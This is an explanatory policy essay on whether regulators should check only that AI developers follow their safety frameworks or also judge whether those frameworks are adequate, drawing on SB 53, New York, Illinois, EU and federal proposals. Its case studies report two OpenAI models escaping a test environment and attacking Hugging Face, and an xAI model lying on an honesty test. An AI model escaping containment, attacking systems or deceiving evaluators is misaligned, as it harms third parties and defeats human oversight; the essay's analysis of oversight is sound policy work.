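# Should regulators review the substance or only the process of AI safety frameworks?

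## What a safety framework contains and what a reviewer can ask about it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. For example, a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, automate large cyberattacks or escape human control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a document in 2025. Developers give these documents different names, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and California's statute uses the term "frontier AI framework".

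A regulator that receives a safety framework can check whether the developer has published it and follows it. It can also judge whether the framework is any good. How much these two tasks differ depends on the framework's content and wording.

### From company policy to legal duty

Frameworks began as voluntary policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed that December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The version list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page begins in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write frameworks, and four more joined later. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on these frameworks.

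A developer may now have two documents, a voluntary policy and one written to address legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which in places goes beyond the law. Anthropic still calls its policy voluntary and deals with any further statutory duties in separate compliance documents. A reviewer therefore has to establish early which text binds the developer, because a promise in the voluntary policy need not appear in the legal document.

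### The usual parts

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest comparison of what safety frameworks contain. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined twelve companies' frameworks and found nine recurring elements, which fall into six groups.

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks had them. Most are described in words. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the second of three cyber tiers when it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A few are numbers. xAI's criterion for releasing a model was that it answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

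Developers test how close a model is to a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before the critical level, so that staff have time to respond. OpenAI sets scores in advance on tests that stand in for the real danger. It then makes what it calls a holistic judgment based on the results and other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour.

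Test results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's abilities. Seven of the twelve frameworks covered it. One of the simplest techniques is to give the model several attempts. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, and the attempts are independent, it will solve it at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). OpenAI therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

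Some safeguards protect the model in use by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts or verifying users. All twelve frameworks included such measures. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because someone who steals a copy can remove the model's refusals. Eleven frameworks covered weight security.

*Release decisions.* This part of a framework explains how test results and safeguards bear on the decision to release a model. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind releases a model that has reached a critical level only after an internal body reviews a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and finds the remaining risk acceptable. That body may consider what rival models already on the market can do. OpenAI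 records why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification.

*Internal governance.* All twelve frameworks had some provision for accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

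Every framework in METR's comparison also had rules for revising it, and developers use them often. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revisions only fix a definition, but version 3.0, in February 2026, changed what Anthropic had committed to do. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Developers have reasons to revise quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that its original framework was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. But a reviewer checking whether a developer kept its commitments needs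 to know which version was in force at the time.

### Five questions

A reviewer can ask five questions about a safety framework, each requiring more evidence and expertise than the one before.

| Question | Kind of review | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer published it? | Process | The developer's website |
| Does it cover the required subjects? | Process | The framework and the list of subjects in the law |
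| Did the developer follow it? | Process | Internal records, staff, sometimes the systems themselves |
| Do its reasons hold up? | Reasons | The evidence and argument behind the developer's decisions |
| Is it good enough? | Substance | An independent view of the risk and of how much is acceptable |

A reviewer needs little more than careful reading to check whether a framework has been published and covers the expected topics. METR, for instance, found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, and a reviewer whose checklist included thresholds could find that gap without visiting the developers. But coverage is a low bar, because a developer can include thresholds and set them far too high.

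A reviewer needs access to the company to find out whether it followed its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an independent firm might do this. The firm could examine organisation charts and public statements, internal reports, staff interviews, or the codebase and monitoring systems. Sources later in this list give more direct evidence of what the company does. The firm could check compliance with the framework's text as written, or first break the text into specific controls and test each one. Anthropic already commits to an outside review of this kind about once a year and limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

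In a review of reasons, the reviewer asks whether the evidence in the developer's account supports its conclusion, without substituting a different one. Anthropic's policy has a separate but similar procedure for its Risk Reports, periodic documents explaining why it thinks its models' risks are justified. Outside experts comment on whether a report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is. They also say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce risk, which makes the procedure partly a review of substance. Anthropic commits to the full procedure only when the Trust asks for a review, or when a report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and the public version has significant redactions.

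A reviewer who wants to assess a developer's reasoning may find little of it in the framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading frameworks with international risk management standards and found that developers seldom justified their choice of thresholds, and that it was unclear how a test score translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. Some of the missing reasoning may exist in internal files.

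Whether a framework is good enough is the hardest of the five questions, because the reviewer needs a standard of acceptable risk to measure it against. Ziosi and colleagues note that aviation has one, which requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has no equivalent that regulators and developers both accept. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the purpose of a framework is to ensure that systemic risks are "acceptable", but somebody still has to decide what level of risk that means.

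### Adherence and adequacy

A reviewer can ask whether the developer did what its framework says (adherence) and whether doing so would keep risk acceptable (adequacy). Homewood and colleagues distinguish the two and limit their proposal to adherence. Google DeepMind assesses each separately in its yearly review of its own framework.

A developer can follow a weak framework to the letter or break a sound one without causing harm. Anthropic has probably done the latter. In an October 2024 self-review, listed on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It said the delay gave staff time to improve the tests. This was a failure of adherence, but if this account is right, it did not reduce safety.

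Anthropic also reported in the same self-review that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including "best-of-N", in which the tester lets the model try a task several times and keeps the best result. It listed this as falling short of the letter of its policy and judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low. This kind of shortfall is harder to verify than a missed deadline because a reviewer has to judge how a competent tester would have run the test, which is already partly a judgment about adequacy.

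### Where the borders blur

Much of the difficulty comes from the wording of the frameworks. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached a critical level for misuse may go ahead if its weights have the recommended level of security, or if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Suppose a reviewer has authority to check only whether the company followed that sentence. A literal reading keeps the reviewer strictly within process, but the company then complies as soon as it makes the assessment, however poor the assessment is, so a developer can hardly fail the check. The reviewer could instead ask whether the assessment had evidence behind it, which is review of reasons, or whether the security really was adequate, which is substantive review.

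Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking a framework into specific controls, but someone still has to make a substantive judgment about which controls count as "adequate" before the checking begins.

Adherence is easier to check when a framework states its thresholds precisely, especially as numbers. A reviewer can check whether xAI's model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions without a theory of biological risk, but can't tell from the count whether these were the right questions or whether 1 in 20 was the right limit. Precise wording leaves the judgement of adequacy to whoever picked the number, whereas vague wording leaves it to the reviewer. A regulator that wants to stay out of substance therefore has an interest in how precisely developers write, even if it never comments on where they set their thresholds.

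### An invented example

The following case is invented. No developer, model or test in it is real.

A developer has published a framework that covers every subject the law lists. Its rule on cyberattacks requires extra safeguards before release if a model solves at least 30 of 50 cyber tasks (60%). The framework doesn't set the number of attempts the model gets at each task. Staff give the model one attempt per task, and it solves 28 (56%). The developer's safety committee approves the result, and the company releases the model without the extra safeguards. With five attempts per task, the model would have solved 36 (72%).

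Publication and coverage are not in dispute here. As the rule is worded, the developer also followed its framework, since 56% is below 60% and the authorised committee approved the release, though a critic could answer that a model "solves" a task if it succeeds on the fifth try. The facts do not show whether the developer's reasons are sound, because they do not include why staff chose a single attempt or whether the committee had any idea what five would have shown. They also do not show whether the framework is good enough, which depends on whether 60% of these 50 tasks is a sensible threshold and on how much harm the released model could do without the extra safeguards.

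## Checking that a framework is published and followed

California, New York and Illinois base their frontier AI legislation on process review. In each state, a large developer must publish a safety framework covering specified subjects, follow it, and tell the truth about it. None of the states specifies how low the framework must keep risk. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and calls the approach an emerging consensus. The developer in the invented case above would have a good defence in all three states, because it followed its cyber rule as worded.

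### Who has to write one

Only a few state bills address catastrophic risks from advanced AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and California's SB 53 was the first to become law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

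This is partly a choice to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for that in a 2025 Carnegie paper on entity-based regulation. They reasoned that much of the danger depends on how a company runs its research and secures its systems, not only on the properties of a single model. SB 53 still uses the computing power used to train a model to decide who is a frontier developer, but a large developer's framework has to cover all its frontier models, including those it uses only in-house.

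The law's definition of catastrophic risk also narrows the duty. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer can leave all other harms out of its framework.

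### What "approaches" leaves to the developer

Under SB 53 a framework is a document that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects. They are:

- using national, international and industry standards
- defining and assessing capability thresholds
- applying safeguards
- reviewing those safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
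- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing risks from the developer's own use of its models

The verb "approaches" leaves nearly all the content to the developer. One company could require extra safeguards when a model solves 30% of a set of cyber tasks and another only at 95%, and both would have described how they approach thresholds. A company could also describe its approach to third parties by writing that it hires outside testers whenever its own staff think it useful, then hire none for years without violating its framework.

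SB 53 sets some minimum requirements. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so a page of aspirations with no procedures arguably would not count. The developer also has to implement what it writes. But the Attorney General could not use the list of subjects a framework must cover to object that a threshold is too high.

An earlier version of the bill required a safety protocol describing the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators later replaced this with the "approaches" wording. They had already removed a yearly independent audit that would have begun in 2030. The final text includes a statement that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but it is among the findings, where it creates no duty.

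### Following it, changing it and describing it

SB 53 makes a large developer's own framework binding. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it, and failing to comply is a violation even if no one is harmed. A late evaluation like Anthropic's in 2024 could count as a violation if the deadline were part of that framework, although the size of the penalty depends on severity.

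Under SB 53, a developer may change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change. Suppose a developer weakens a threshold on 1 March, releases a model under the new threshold on 2 March, and publishes the new text with a page of reasons on 30 March. It has met the deadline, but the law doesn't specify which version governed the 2 March release. The law also sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could simply cite its competitors' weaker rules.

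However, the developer would have had to publish a transparency report on 2 March. A large developer must publish one with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes the kind of redaction and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

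A separate rule bans all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to comply has no such exemption, so a company that honestly misread its own framework might escape liability for saying it had complied and still be liable for not complying.

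### Enforcement

Only California's Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company required to have a framework. The total penalty for a serious breach depends on how a court counts violations. For instance, if a company used a model for a month without a promised safeguard, a court could count that as one violation or many.

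SB 53 is weaker on detecting violations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a little harsh, because large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. But this information all comes from the developer or its staff, and SB 53 gives neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services a new power to inspect a company or test a model.

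New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach, with some additions. The Illinois details below come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the framework must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describe each subject "in detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each subject |
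| Start of the framework duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Other oversight | Risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | New office with power to make rules | Yearly outside audit of compliance |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

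New York's requirement for detail may matter more than its higher penalties. It lets a reviewer reject a paragraph on thresholds because it names no test and no score, without judging what the score should be. That would fix part of the problem in the invented case, where the framework never stated how many attempts the model got at each task. The new office, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, could use its rulemaking power to spell out what counts as detail, for example by requiring developers to state how they elicit a model's abilities. But a rule that developers must allow at least five attempts would set a standard of good testing, and developers could argue that the Act gives the office no authority to do that.

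Illinois uses the same verb as California and focuses on checking compliance. Besides undergoing the audit, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement from 2027, naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. They must also publish the summaries in their transparency reports in machine-readable form to make their claims easier to verify.

### The duties that legislators dropped

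The legislatures of California and New York both started with bills that imposed substantive duties. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their largest models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025, contained a similar ban on deployment, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

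Neither duty survived. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and appointed a working group to recommend an approach, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). SB 53 was based on that group's advice. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that removed the deployment ban and brought the text close to California's.

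A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it perfectly complies with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that a careful developer would have done more, and a court would have had to decide what care required. Legislators left that question out of SB 53. It was the one regulators and courts would have found hardest to answer, but also the only one that addressed whether the public was safe.

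### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI was not sure that the model had High-level abilities, but it could not rule them out because the model had passed the company's thresholds on all three cyber tests, so it applied the label as a precaution.

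In the table of requirements in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safeguards column for High cyber capability includes protections against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", and states no other condition. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments and California law by releasing a model without these protections, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

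OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had intended to require the protections only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The phrase does appear in the framework, in the column next to the safeguard, which explains the risk that a model able to both hack and act alone for long periods might get past the company's own monitoring. OpenAI read that explanation as limiting when the safeguard applies.

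On the text alone, the Midas Project has the stronger argument. The column that lists the requirements does not include the autonomy condition. A second table in the framework already requires a misalignment safeguards report for a model with long-range autonomy and High capability in any category, so the cyber entry would add little if it also depended on autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from when this version appeared, also listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but qualified this with "probably", which suggests that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity later.

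A regulator that accepted the narrower meaning would need to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. This evidence does not prove that the model could run an attack undirected. But OpenAI treated uncertainty about autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards, even though it had treated uncertainty about cyber ability as a reason to apply the High label.

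The law provides little guidance when a developer interprets its own framework. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. OpenAI stated its narrower reading in the system card and promised to add it to a later version of the framework. If that note changed what the framework required, it was arguably a material modification, which requires a revised text and a justification within 30 days. If it only clarified the framework, neither was required. The developer's account of what it originally meant therefore affects both whether it changed the rule and whether it broke it.

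California did not publicly settle the question at the time. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. When she covered the subject again in July, she reported no finding by the state.

### The "Critical" threshold

By then the Midas Project had a stronger case. In July two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. If so, the misalignment protections were required even under OpenAI's narrower reading. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, asked where they were.

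Several experts also argued that the models had reached Critical, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. At that level OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

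Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, but he conceded that "of all severity levels" left OpenAI room to argue. The models might not have used the most serious class of flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. That argument applies only to the first test. For the second, a reviewer would have to decide whether the strategy was novel, whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and how general the models' goal had been. The framework defines none of these terms in numbers. To apply them, a reviewer would need the logs of the attack and some expertise in computer security, even though the question is formally whether OpenAI followed its framework.

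OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold but promised a technical report. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a different, unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security. The company did not say whether the July models had met the Critical threshold.

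Whether this kept the promise to halt is also debatable. OpenAI had found only that Astra "may" be Critical, and the framework does not state how sure the company must be before it stops. OpenAI stopped only some of the work. The framework also lets development resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and the company could say that its new isolation and monitoring rules specified such safeguards. A regulator that reviewed only process could ask for the dates and documents, but it would still have to decide what "halt" means.

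The dispute over the July models therefore ended without a ruling on the threshold. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused the company of breaking its own policies, but its first page cited unfair competition and public nuisance law, not SB 53.

It is also unclear which document SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. In February Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in California, but in July she called the framework voluntary. Between those statements, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. The new document uses SB 53's threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. This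 suggests that the newer document is the statutory one from May onwards. But SB 53 defines a framework by its content, not its title, and its ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk applies whichever document a company is discussing.

More precise wording would have helped OpenAI's critics, but even when anyone can check a number, a company can still dispute which models the rule covers. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account of the Midas Project's findings, describes a rule in xAI's August 2025 framework against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding.

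### The case for stopping at process

The case for leaving substance alone comes mostly from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, develops the argument. It holds that developers have much of the relevant expertise, so the law should let them design their own safety practices but require them to disclose the evidence, and government should then verify their claims. Some of the people behind the California report have since moved to organisations with a stake in whether regulators review substance: one author to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser, Dean Ball, to OpenAI.

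The speed of change is a large part of the reasoning. Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma for governments, in which acting early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to Gallagher, Ball has argued that SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing methods, because policymakers cannot define the best standards while the technology changes so fast. OpenAI's experience supports this argument, since by its own account the company had outgrown its April 2025 framework by August 2026. A legislature that had copied the 2025 thresholds into a statute would have had to amend it.

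On this view, SB 53 is mainly a way to collect evidence for later rules. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. Those recommendations cover who counts as a frontier developer, but not what a framework should contain.

The argument from evidence also supports a more demanding process law than California's. If the first years are for learning which thresholds and tests work, legislators need frameworks specific enough to compare. They learn little from a developer that only describes how it "approaches" thresholds. New York's requirement to describe them "in detail" fits this purpose better, as would the "specific detail" wording that California removed. Verification matters for the same reason. Singer and colleagues write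 that the approach empowers government to verify companies' claims about risks and the effectiveness of their practices, but SB 53's tools for this consist largely of documents that the companies write. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

Expertise is the less convincing part of the argument. Developers know their systems better than a state agency does, but that is a better reason to let them draft the rules than to let them decide how much risk the public should bear. A company can know exactly how dangerous a model is and still have commercial reasons to set a lenient threshold. Johnston told Nolan that the law's minimum requirement was "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

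### The easiest framework to follow

The duty to comply makes this problem worse in one respect, because SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking a framework but not for writing a weak one. A developer that promises five rounds of testing and completes four has broken its framework, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and completes one round probably has not. Each specific promise therefore adds legal risk, which a company's lawyers can remove by deleting the promise. This is a well-known risk of management-based regulation, in which firms must follow plans they write themselves.

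There are signs that companies have responded in this way. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its compliance document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She predicts that self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". OpenAI later split its framework into two documents, which fits the prediction. But these are only two companies, and a company could also want a separate legal document because several laws have different requirements.

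The law is not the only cause. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from its voluntary policy, where SB 53's penalties were not the obvious threat. Its chief scientist blamed competitors who were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, also said that binding thresholds had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. If he is right, a strict framework can distort the tests that trigger its requirements, and a regulator that checks only adherence would see a company passing tests that its staff had reasons to run less rigorously.

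Publicity gives companies a reason not to weaken their frameworks. The Midas Project could compare Anthropic's two documents because both were public, and a company that weakens its statutory framework has to publish the change and a reason for it. Customers, employees and journalists may punish a company for giving a bad reason, even though the Attorney General cannot. This pressure works best on companies that care about a reputation for safety, which are probably not the ones with the weakest frameworks.

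More checking alone would not close the gap. Gallagher expects an auditor would find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework was easy to follow. To get a different result, the state would need a rule about what the framework must contain.

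## Judging whether a framework is good enough

To judge whether a safety framework is good enough, a regulator first needs a standard, such as a risk level that the framework must keep a model below or a kind of testing that every developer must do. It also needs evidence about the model and its safeguards, and must then judge whether that evidence meets the standard. Finally, the judgement needs a consequence, such as an order to change the framework or hold back a release.

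In the invented case, the developer gave its model one attempt at each cyber task, and the model scored just below the threshold for extra safeguards. Suppose the law required developers to allow as many attempts as a determined attacker would make. A reviewer could ask for a run with five attempts at each task, see the score rise from 28 tasks to 36, conclude that the original test had understated the danger, and require the safeguards. Without access to the model, the reviewer would never learn of the higher score, and with access but no power to order anything, it could only record its disagreement.

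The EU already has a regulator that can take all these steps. Members of Congress, companies and advocacy groups have proposed several American versions. US courts can judge a developer's safeguards too, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

### The EU's AI Office

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This range is wider than SB 53's. The EU Act sets no figure for how much risk may remain.

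The Code of Practice lets each company decide first whether a risk is acceptable. The Code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must leave a margin for error. It can go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable under that test. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed and has to show compliance some other way.

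SB 53 and the Code both let companies choose their own thresholds, but under the Code a company must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The company sends the Office its framework and, before releasing a model, a report on why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. A company that set its cyber threshold at 95% of tasks would have to defend that number, and the Office could answer that the company had not reduced the risk as the Act requires. The Office can therefore ask all five review questions, including whether the framework is good enough. But it has no agreed threshold to hold a company to, and the EU's courts would make the final decision in a dispute.

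Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce its view. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), and require a company to fix problems or take a model off the market (Article 93). It can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

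The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. It did not change the dates for the rules on advanced general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, with the Commission able to enforce them a year later.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers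 of some of the world's most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and that a panel of 60 independent experts has begun meeting to support it.

These requests could lead to substantive review, because the Office can evaluate a model itself if a company's answers are insufficient. It does not appear to have ordered any company to strengthen its framework or fined one for a weak framework, so nobody yet knows how demanding "acceptable" will be. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also faces pressure against strict enforcement.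 When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

### Federal proposals in the United States

No US agency has comparable powers under a federal statute. Three proposals directly address the review of frameworks and developers' safeguards. They disagree mainly about who should judge adequacy and what should happen when a developer falls short. Several of the bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) deal with other matters, such as requiring companies to keep a way to shut down their models.

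Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 for its lack of verification, would give the government the largest role. Its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered framework. A developer would have to explain how it tests for each of five kinds of risk and why those tests are sufficient. It would also have to define its thresholds by model behaviour or test results and include conditions for stopping development or deployment. These requirements alone would rule out much of the vague wording in current frameworks.

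ARI separates compliance assurance, which checks that a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks that the framework meets the federal standards. Private firms could eventually help with compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself, because ARI considers this a public policy decision. During a dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt development or deployment. This would give the regulator a lot of leverage, because a company could lose months even if it eventually won.

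Under the blueprint, the regulator would decide how low risk must be, drawing on developers' published commitments, government analysis, independent research and earlier examinations. If one company showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. ARI's standards would therefore start close to what the more careful companies already do.

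The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does define an acceptable level of risk, at least in words. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. A developer's mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". This cost-benefit test would let a developer justify releasing a more dangerous model by pointing to larger benefits, for example in medicine.

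Private firms would do most of the judging. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license "independent verification organizations", and each very large developer would have to hire one. A developer would count as very large if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. At least every six months, the verifier would report on whether the company's framework and safeguards achieved acceptable mitigation, and recommend corrections. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it had responded or planned to respond.

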